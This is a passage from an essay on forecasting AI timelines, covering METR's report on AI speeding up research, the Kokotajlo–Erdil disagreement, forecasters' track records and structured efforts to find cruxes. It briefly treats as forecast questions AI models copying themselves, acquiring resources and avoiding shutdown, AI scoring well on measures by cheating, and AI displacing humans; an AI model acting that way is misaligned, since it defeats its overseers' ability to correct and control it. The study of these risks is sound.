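| AI fully automates that research by the end of 2028 | 80% | 55% |
| Progress then accelerates sharply on roughly the same hardware | 80% | 50% |
| The gains extend to all cognitive work by the end of 2029 | 85% | 60% |
| All four | 52% | 13% |

Jun and Karim never differ by more than 30 percentage points on any step, and Karim doesn't think any of the steps is unlikely. But Jun ends up thinking it four times as likely as Karim does that AI will reach superintelligence by this route.

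If METR's report convinced Karim that AI is greatly speeding up research, his 13% would rise to about 17%. If it also convinced him that full automation by the end of 2028 was certain, his estimate would rise to 30%. No further evidence about the automation of AI research would raise it above that, because his remaining doubts are about what happens after that research is automated. Tadepalli objected to the November reaction for the same reason, since METR did not study those later steps.

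Multiplying probabilities can also make superintelligence look less likely than it is. Each estimate has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, and people often forget how much that assumption should raise the estimate. An AI that had already produced ten years of progress in six months would probably be good at many things besides research. Someone can make almost any outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a probability of 80%. The table also covers only one route, and AI could reach superintelligence more slowly, with more hardware and human researchers.

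### Full automation in 2027

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7), which they calculated was five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgment about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
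| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson that assumes a software-only singularity | 2027 |
| Run their own full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

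Most of these methods extend a recent trend without allowing for further acceleration from automation, so the authors think the resulting dates may be too late. But the staff's reports may be exaggerated, and the Davidson model assumes the feedback loop that sceptics doubt. The group's members expect SAR in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually every task, will arrive before 2028.

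The February date is the most fragile. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. The group got the new date by keeping only the runs in which that speed-up happened. This is reasonable if METR is right, but someone who had trusted the model should also have asked whether METR was wrong. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting such a speed-up if it was real, and a 10% chance if it was not. METR's report would then raise the chance that it was real from 4% to only 25%. Accepting METR's figure therefore means distrusting the model, and Lifland and colleagues discuss several ways in which it may have been wrong, without reaching firm conclusions.

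How much people changed their forecasts also depended on what they had expected. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz had already taken the companies' statements seriously, so METR's report changed his forecast little, and he thinks many others were correcting for evidence they had ignored. In a later post, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

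### Acceleration on the same hardware

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the software-only singularity, which depends on two opposing effects. Once AI does all the research, better software gives a company more or better researchers on the same chips. But the easiest improvements come first, so each further one takes more research.

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes a year, and each doubling lets the AIs do twice as much research per month. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. Ten doublings take under four years and make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes eighteen months and the third more than two years, so progress slows down.

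The need for experiments can stop progress from accelerating. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour while experimental compute stays fixed multiplies research output by only 1.46. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes slightly longer than the first, and ten take eleven years instead of four. But better software could also let the same chips run twice as many experiments. Research output would then double, and ten doublings would again take less than four years.

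Nobody has measured these quantities in a company where AI does all the research. METR could not test the loop at Anthropic, where people still do the most important work. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR of "signs of life". In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers it significant that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The details of that finding are redacted, and it covers a year in which AI assists people, so it is limited evidence of what happens once AI replaces them.

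Erdil told Patel that he stays at 10–20% because the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence in a loop that continues through many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo, who is above 50%, argues that companies are close to automating the whole research process and that progress will then probably accelerate greatly. He expects the faster research to fix the weaknesses of current systems, such as how much data they need to learn something.

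Forecasters could ask about this step separately. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress would be to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Such a question lets people disagree about the consequences of automation without agreeing on when it will happen.

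### Whether the gains reach other work

Kokotajlo expects weaknesses to disappear as research speeds up, but this depends on whether AI researchers can fix them without going outside the field. Patel thinks they can, because progress in AI is easy to check. A program can measure how well a model predicts new text or how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen. Methods that work in one field also often work in others. The transformer, for example, came out of translation research and is now also used to generate images.

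Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses, argues that finding good measures is most of the work of building AGI. Researchers have to turn a vague goal into something a program can grade, without letting the AI score well by cheating. Patel replies that several good measures already exist, but his examples test learning and discovery, not whether an AI can handle a difficult client.

Tadepalli says AI might improve slowly at other work because someone has to collect data on it, and he finds a bottleneck in such loosely defined work generally plausible. Patel commissioned a study of how pretraining improved between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better network designs did, but the data improved mainly because people filtered text more carefully and generated more synthetic text. AI researchers can do both without expertise in other fields. The study is good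 evidence that pretraining has not depended on outside experts, but because it covered public collections of text, it is weaker evidence about skills that people rarely write down.

### How Kokotajlo's and Erdil's dates moved

In November 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil compared forecasts in a dialogue called *AI Timelines*. Their median estimates for when AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote were 4, 13 and 40 years, respectively. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work. The table puts these forecasts beside later ones by Kokotajlo and Erdil.

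| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 2027 (remote jobs) | 2063 (remote jobs) |
| April 2025 | 2028 (AGI) | About 2045 (remote work) |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 (AGI) | |
| August 2026 | End of 2028 (SAR) | |
| November 2026 | 2027 (SAR) | 2040 (full automation) |

The changes are approximate because the forecasts use different milestones. A superhuman AI researcher should arrive before AGI, so Kokotajlo's latest dates look earlier relative to his January forecast than they would if both forecasts used the same milestone.

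Kokotajlo moved his forecast more than two years later, then moved it back to roughly where it was in 2023. Erdil's forecast has moved 23 years earlier since 2023, so the gap between them has shrunk mostly because Erdil changed his mind. This does not show that Kokotajlo was right, since neither man's milestone has arrived. Erdil's two moves in the same direction also don't show that he changes his mind too slowly, because if each move were equally likely to be earlier or later, the second would match the first half the time.

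Tadepalli calls the recent changes of mind suspiciously asymmetric. Kokotajlo's move towards later dates in 2025 is a counterexample, and one should expect some asymmetry. For example, a forecaster might have given SAR in 2027 a 25% chance before METR's report, with a 20% chance that METR would find a doubling and a plan to move to 55% if it did. To be consistent, they should have moved down to 17.5% if METR found anything less, so the surprising result would move them up 30 points and the expected one down 7.5. Anyone who moved a long way in November can check their reasoning by asking whether they would have moved at all if METR had found no acceleration.

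Small changes in belief can also cause large swings in the dates. Mowshowitz notes that when progress is exponential, slight changes in how fast it accelerates can make events happen much earlier or later. Medians exaggerate the effect when a forecast combines a fast possibility with a slow one. Suppose Erdil gives a 15% chance to full automation by the end of 2029 through a software-only singularity, and spreads the other 85% over later years so that his median is 2040. If he raised the 15% to 45%, his median would probably fall in the early 2030s, because he would need only five more percentage points to reach 50%. Patel had expected Kokotajlo and Erdil to debate, but they agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different.

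## Whose forecasts have been right

Someone who cannot tell whether Kokotajlo or Erdil has the better argument might ask what sort of person has predicted AI well in the past. Forecasters can earn trust by knowing how AI works, by forecasting well in general, or by having seen systems that the public has not.

Predicting when an invention will arrive is a different skill from understanding how it works, and AI researchers get almost no practice at it. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) lists the conditions under which psychologists have found that experts judge well, including repeated tasks and quick feedback. Weather forecasters get both every day, but a researcher who predicted in 1990 that AGI would arrive in 2030 still doesn't know whether the prediction was right.

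Superforecasters get feedback on their forecasts. Most earned the title by answering questions about geopolitics, and their accuracy has held up over several years, according to the LEAP white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). It is less clear how well this skill carries over to other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found superforecasters and specialists almost equally accurate on short-term questions in the specialists' own fields. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but neither beat simple algorithms. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on standard questions, but that researchers still have to learn how their accuracy declines on less standard ones. The date of AGI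 is one of the least standard questions forecasters try to answer.

A company insider who uses a model six months before its release has a large advantage in predicting next year's test scores, but only a small one in predicting what AI will be able to do in 2040. Someone who thinks automated research will lead straight to AGI has reason to give that advantage more weight, because insiders can watch that research.

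### What calibration measures

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% chance should happen. When forecasters predict a quantity, such as a test score, they can give a range that they are 80% sure contains the true value. About 80% of those ranges should contain it.

Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The person who always says 30% scores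 0.21. A calibrated forecaster who says 80% on a third of the days and 5% on the rest scores about 0.085.

A short record reveals little about calibration. Suppose two people each give seven ranges that they are 80% sure contain the right answer. One is calibrated and is right 80% of the time, while the other is overconfident and is right only 60% of the time. The calibrated person has a 42% chance of missing at least two of the seven, and the overconfident person has an 84% chance, so two or more misses are only about twice as likely if someone is overconfident. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting lacks the resolved forecasts needed to measure calibration, so any long record has to come from other questions.

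### Early predictions, and a study that compared the wrong groups

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Hardly anyone knew more about AI than these two, but they may not have been typical of the field. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most seem to have thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

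Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns in past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Two researchers had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the source gave a range and the median if it reported a group's predictions. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones and from those that had already failed. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could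 check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the 2012 paper's spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. This put Goertzel, who has spent his career trying to build AGI, among the non-experts, and Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the 1970 *Life* article, among the experts. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

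Armstrong then sorted the predictors again, and Grace published the result. AGI researchers put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that the median AGI researcher was about two decades more optimistic than the median among other AI researchers. These differences don't show which group was right.

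The data were too thin to show much. With groups of 62 and 33, a real difference of 20 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The database also seems to count Michie's whole survey as one prediction, the same as one person's remark. The comparison with failed predictions is weak too, because by 2012 the only predictions that could have failed were those that AI would arrive before then.

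### Predictions for 2025

Short-term forecasts give a better test. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted in a survey where several measures of AI would stand at the end of the year, and Epoch AI published an analysis of their answers. The last column of the table covers the respondents who gave 80% ranges.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
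|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
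| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, while the one for revenue was only about half the true figure. Across all the questions, 77% of the 906 ranges contained the result, which suggests excellent calibration, but this is much weaker evidence than 906 separate questions would provide because there were only seven results. When revenue grew far faster than people expected, for example, 42% of the ranges for it missed at once.

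Epoch AI also compared people who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030 with people who expected this later. On the five tests of AI ability, the later-date group had an average score of 0.059 and the earlier-date group −0.014. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good at forecasting, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 39% of the time, so the results on these questions give no reason to trust one group more than the other.

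The comparison included few thorough sceptics. Half the participants expected the milestone by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so those with "long" timelines mostly had dates in the 2030s. Someone who expects AGI late can also still predict high scores. Lifland and Erdil, for example, disagree mainly about what high scores would mean.

### The mathematics forecasts

In Todd's review of the 18 months to October 2026, cautious forecasters did worse at predicting AI progress. Company leaders expected it slightly too soon, and what they predicted within six months generally took six to 18. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's spring survey, for example, respondents predicted the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any AI would reach by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and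 the median superforecaster 3.5, but METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. But cautious forecasters were right about the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, as did Todd, and there has been none.

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. After joining the LEAP panel in August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026, which was more than most panellists expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

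Part of the explanation, he says, is that he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. One way to allow for this is to extrapolate the odds of solving a problem instead of the percentage. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, solved 18.7% of the problems in Epoch's own tests, which is odds of 0.23. A year later the best score was 40.7%, and the odds had tripled to 0.69. If they had tripled again in 2026, the score would have reached 67%. Extrapolating the odds could therefore have removed a little over half of the error. The rest came from a real acceleration, because the odds actually rose 23-fold in about nine months.

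Forecasts about famous unsolved problems were less accurate. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. A quarter of the experts on the LEAP panel put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 30% or less. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, was proved with AI in November.

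If a person thinks success is equally likely every year, an even chance by 2054 implies only about a 4% chance by September 2026. For the most cautious quarter of the LEAP experts, the same calculation gives at most about 3%. Events with a 3% chance do happen, so this result alone does not prove that anyone reasoned badly. But suppose an observer had trusted two people equally, and one gave the event a 20% chance while the other gave it 3%. Under the rule Christiano used for his Olympiad bet, the observer should now give the first person almost seven times as much weight as the second, at least on mathematics.

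Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody can date. They argued that people are fairly good at predicting progress that comes from steady work and money, and bad at predicting new insights. In 2012, when the problem was 153 years old, Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that Alexander applied to AI designs, would have given it an 8% chance of being solved by 2026. The rule failed to allow for AI that could do mathematics, and people who expect AI to automate its own research think that forecasts of AGI based on past human progress fail for the same reason.

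### How *AI 2027* has fared

Kokotajlo's group made unusually detailed predictions in *AI 2027* and has graded them itself. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the speed of real progress with the scenario's. At a pace of 75%, changes that take nine months in the scenario take twelve in reality. They estimated the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and raised it to about 75% in July, when they had more data. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

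The scenario's individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. It underestimated revenue, predicting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd. China has not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project thinks its largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in the public's mind.

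In *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the scenario's authors suggested treating it as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile. Progress was somewhat slower than the scenario described, as he should have expected given that estimate. Todd rates the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

Kokotajlo also uses the grade to make new forecasts. The scenario began in April 2025 and had AI automating coding 21 months later. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 28 months, until about August 2027, and at 60% it would take 35 months, until early 2028. The calculation assumes the rest of the scenario will run at the same speed as its beginning, which some sceptics dispute.

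The grade also depends on quantities nobody can observe directly. In August, AI's speedup of AI research was the measure furthest behind the scenario's pace, partly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start. After METR's report in November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speedup was five months ahead of schedule.

### From test scores to AGI dates

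Whether a bad forecast of test scores should change someone's date for AGI depends on how they arrived at the date. Suppose Lena and Marco both said 2036. Lena expected AI to reach 94% on FrontierMath in 2030 and to need another six years after that. AI got there in 2026, so she should now say 2032, unless she has found a reason to expect a longer gap. Marco has no reason to change his date, because he expected high scores early and thinks such tests leave out most of what AGI needs.

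Superforecasters who underestimated the scores are more like Lena, and many seem to have changed their minds. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20.

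Marco's view has had a partial test too. If AI were only getting better at tests, customers might be slow to pay for it. But the participants in the 2025 survey, who were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, underestimated revenue by half. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI may be getting useful faster than even people with short timelines predict. In his defense, Marco can cite the lack of a visible effect on GDP, and revenue can grow because more people use AI for the same narrow range of work.

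Several wrong forecasts can also come from one mistake. In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose numbers halfway between the fast trend and the old one. The fast trend continued, and his forecasts for quite different tests were too low for the same reason. They should count as roughly one error, but that error could matter a great deal for AGI, because its arrival date may depend on whether the same trend continues.

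Another worry is that people who always predict fast progress will look wise whenever progress is fast. The record before 2025 gives this some support. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted dates for 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compared their answers with events after ChatGPT appeared, judged them "just right" overall. But jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* found that public predictions for 2025 had mostly overestimated AI. In 2024, for example, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. This result is compatible with Todd's findings, because he relied largely on surveys in which everyone answered the same questions, whereas jessicata collected predictions that people had chosen to make. jessicata warns that those who make striking short-term predictions tend to be the optimists.

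The choice of deadline can also decide who looks right. jessicata marks as false a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. His Brier score on that question is 0.36 (lower is better), while a sceptic who said 1% would have scored 0.0001. If the question had been about 2026 and any AI, and the two had said 80% and 3%, McLau would have scored 0.04 and the sceptic 0.94. A question about 2025 alone favours the median researcher, who was wrong by almost three decades, over McLau, who was wrong by nine months.

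People who expect AGI soon can reply that the fast period has now lasted about two years, and that forecasters who expected a return to the slower trend have repeatedly been wrong. That is a good reason to stop assuming by default that the slower trend will return. It is weaker evidence about the 2030s, because companies may by then have exhausted the methods behind the present trend.

### Incentives and selection

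Company leaders gain investors and recruits when people believe that AGI is near, yet in Todd's review their forecasts were the most accurate of any group. Their access to unreleased models may have outweighed any bias. Or they may be biased towards predicting fast progress and have been judged in a period when progress happened to be fast.

Guesses about motives can mislead forecasters too. Many participants in the 2025 survey thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores on hacking tasks, because these would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason they predicted 62% on Cybench, 20 points below the result.

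People who think AI has a great future are more likely to become AI researchers. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guessed that this selection made the median prediction about two decades too early. Optimistic predictions are also more likely to reach the public, but it guessed that this effect was less than a decade. The selection may be real, but researchers' forecast of 2054 for a famous mathematics problem was already much too late, and adding twenty years to correct for optimism would have made it worse. Some researchers also have a motive for pessimism, because they spent their careers on methods that language models overtook and so have reason to hope that language models will fail.

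Critics known for doubting AI and writers known for warning that it is about to become dangerous would both lose some of their audience if they changed their minds. Both groups also have mixed records. Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of 2025, as jessicata records. But when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AI's progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd, and Schmidt was right. Three-quarters of the people who took the 2025 survey gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to do every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The respondents belong to a community that takes short timelines seriously, but their revenue forecasts were still too low.

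Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Independence removes one motive for bias, but it usually means less access to unreleased systems. Motives are most useful for judging forecasters with no track record. Once someone has made many predictions with dates, their errors are better evidence of bias than their employer is.

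Few companies have made an official prediction precise enough to check. Anthropic made one in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That deadline is now only months away, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons to doubt the prediction.

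## Structured attempts to find the source of a disagreement

A person's record can help others decide how far to trust them, but it doesn't explain why two people disagree. To find out why, researchers have had opponents talk for weeks and have mapped the arguments of people who never met. Some opponents have also written down what they agree on, and some have bet against each other. Much of this work is a search for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's overall view.

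### What makes a question a crux

For a question to be a crux between two people, they have to expect different answers, and each has to be ready to move if the other turns out to be right. Suppose Nadia gives AGI by 2035 a 70% chance and Oskar gives it 20%. They consider whether AI will do all the research at a leading AI company by the end of 2028. Nadia thinks this 75% likely. If it happens she will raise her estimate for AGI to 84%, and if it doesn't she will lower it to 28%. Her present estimate has to be the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each is:

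0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 28% = 70%

Oskar thinks a yes is 20% likely, and would move to 60% after a yes or 10% after a no. He and Nadia are 50 points apart now. A yes would narrow the gap to 24 points and a no would narrow it to 18, so either answer would close more than half of it. Nadia expects to move 21 points on average (a 75% chance of moving 14 and a 25% chance of moving 42), and Oskar expects to move 16.

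The table compares this question with two that are not cruxes.

| Question | Chance of yes (Nadia, Oskar) | Nadia after yes or no | Oskar after yes or no | Gap after yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all research at a leading company by the end of 2028 | 75%, 20% | 84% or 28% | 60% or 10% | 24 or 18 |
| A novel written by AI wins a major prize by then | 40%, 10% | 70% or 70% | 20% or 20% | 50 or 50 |
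| A war halts chip production for ten years | 2%, 2% | 21% or 71% | 5% or 20.3% | 16 or 50.7 |

The novel fails because neither person would change their estimate. The war would change both estimates a lot, but the two people agree on how likely it is, so they can't expect the answer to bring them closer. Each person's present estimate is the average of the estimates they would hold after a war and after no war, weighted by how likely they think each is. Since both use the same weights, the gaps between them in the two cases must also average out to the present gap, provided the same person stays higher. Here the gap would be 16 with a war (2% likely) and 50.7 without one (98% likely), which averages to the present 50.

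The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method called double crux for finding such questions in conversation. Each person lists the beliefs their opinion depends on, and the two look for a belief they disagree about that would change either person's opinion if they turned out to be wrong about it. They then make it concrete enough to check, or treat it as the new topic and start again. Kokotajlo and Erdil's exchange came close to this when it led back to the software-only singularity.

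Most evidence that the method works comes from people who teach or practise it. Gregory Lewis objected in *Contra double crux* (2017) that thoughtful people seldom rest an opinion on one belief. If Oskar's 20% depends on ten separate considerations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, talking him out of one of them raises his estimate only to 24%.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists estimated the chance of various disasters, worked together, and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert ended with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the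 median was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters.

The experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future, and their differences were modest. The experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but it happened before either date. Since the two groups were about equally accurate on short-term questions, their scores so far give little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

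Some readers blamed the tournament. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never met the arguments about AI before, and that they had too little time to absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant noticed few people with real expertise in machine learning, and another said that discussion tailed off. The institute designed its next project partly to test these complaints.

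### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together, often under a neutral umpire, to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people. It concerned the risk from AI, and participants were not asked what year AGI would arrive.

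Eleven participants were sceptics who had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament and had argued their case well. The organisers expected the other eleven to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They found this second group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then through a wider search for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. "Existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

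The sceptics read background material chosen by people who worry about AI, and most of them questioned outside experts in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and both proposed cruxes. The group came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions and asked participants to spend ten minutes forecasting each one, and about an hour on each of four more.

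| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI surpasses human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World output grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

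The sceptics had little to do with even the small fall from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six credited the public and political reaction to AI that spring, just after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used.

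### How little the best question would settle

The strongest crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. Rosenberg and colleagues give the figures for Blake, a sceptic who thought this conclusion 15% likely, and Yael, who was concerned and thought it 31.5% likely (both names are aliases).

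| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Taking 22.2% as a compromise between their two probabilities for a yes, the expected gap is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

Waiting seven and a half years for the answer to this question is expected to close only one point of the 22.7-point gap between Yael and Blake. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5.35%, slightly more than simple subtraction gives, because they measure disagreement with a logarithmic formula. The expected narrowing comes from the likelier answer, no, which would make Yael worry less and hardly change Blake's view. A yes would push them further apart. The same question would do more to narrow the disagreement between other pairs, including one pair for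 whom it would remove 23%.

Another question would be expected to widen the gap. The organisers asked whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. Riley, one of the concerned, would drop from 30% to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic whose estimate was practically zero, wouldn't change it either way. The expected gap stays the same under Riley's own probabilities, but it widens under the compromise probability, which gives more weight to a no than Riley does because Claire thought a yes very unlikely.

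One of the 33 short questions was whether AI would, by 2030, solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of Hilbert's open problems (a famous list from 1900) or the Collatz conjecture, and it has already done so. The median sceptic had given this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the sceptics should gain some credit under Christiano's rule. But the result should hardly affect the main dispute. The median sceptic's forecast on that dispute was 0.12% if AI succeeded and 0.10% if it did not, while the median concerned participant's was 20% if it succeeded and about 24% if it did not.

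### What the project shows about timelines

The sceptics and the concerned both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work this century, so doubt that AGI is possible can't explain the sceptics' low estimates of risk. The sceptics expected a long delay between AI that can do most cognitive work and AI that runs the world. They mentioned a "long tail" of tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and a shortage of suitable training data. They also gave a 20% chance that AI with these cognitive abilities would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, while the concerned gave 4%.

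Much of the disagreement about risk was about timing. Both groups were asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and widespread misery. The concerned group gave a 40% chance over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group gave a 35% chance before 2100, while the sceptics gave 7.6% for that period, 12% for the following century and 20% after that.

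The project provides only indirect evidence about AGI timelines, because two people who both see a 90% chance of AGI by 2100 could have median dates of 2030 and 2080. It does show that people can agree about AGI's arrival this century but give dates for its largest effects that are four hundred years apart.

A date can also matter less than what people infer from it. The two groups' estimates for 15% growth by 2070 did not overlap, with the lowest among the concerned at 15% and the highest among the sceptics at 11.2%. Yet ten participants thought such growth would indicate higher risk, eight lower risk, and four neither. Some thought it would prove that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would prove that powerful AI existed.

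### Mapping the premises

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026 into present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. It then pairs optimists with pessimists and looks for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if all the others were settled.

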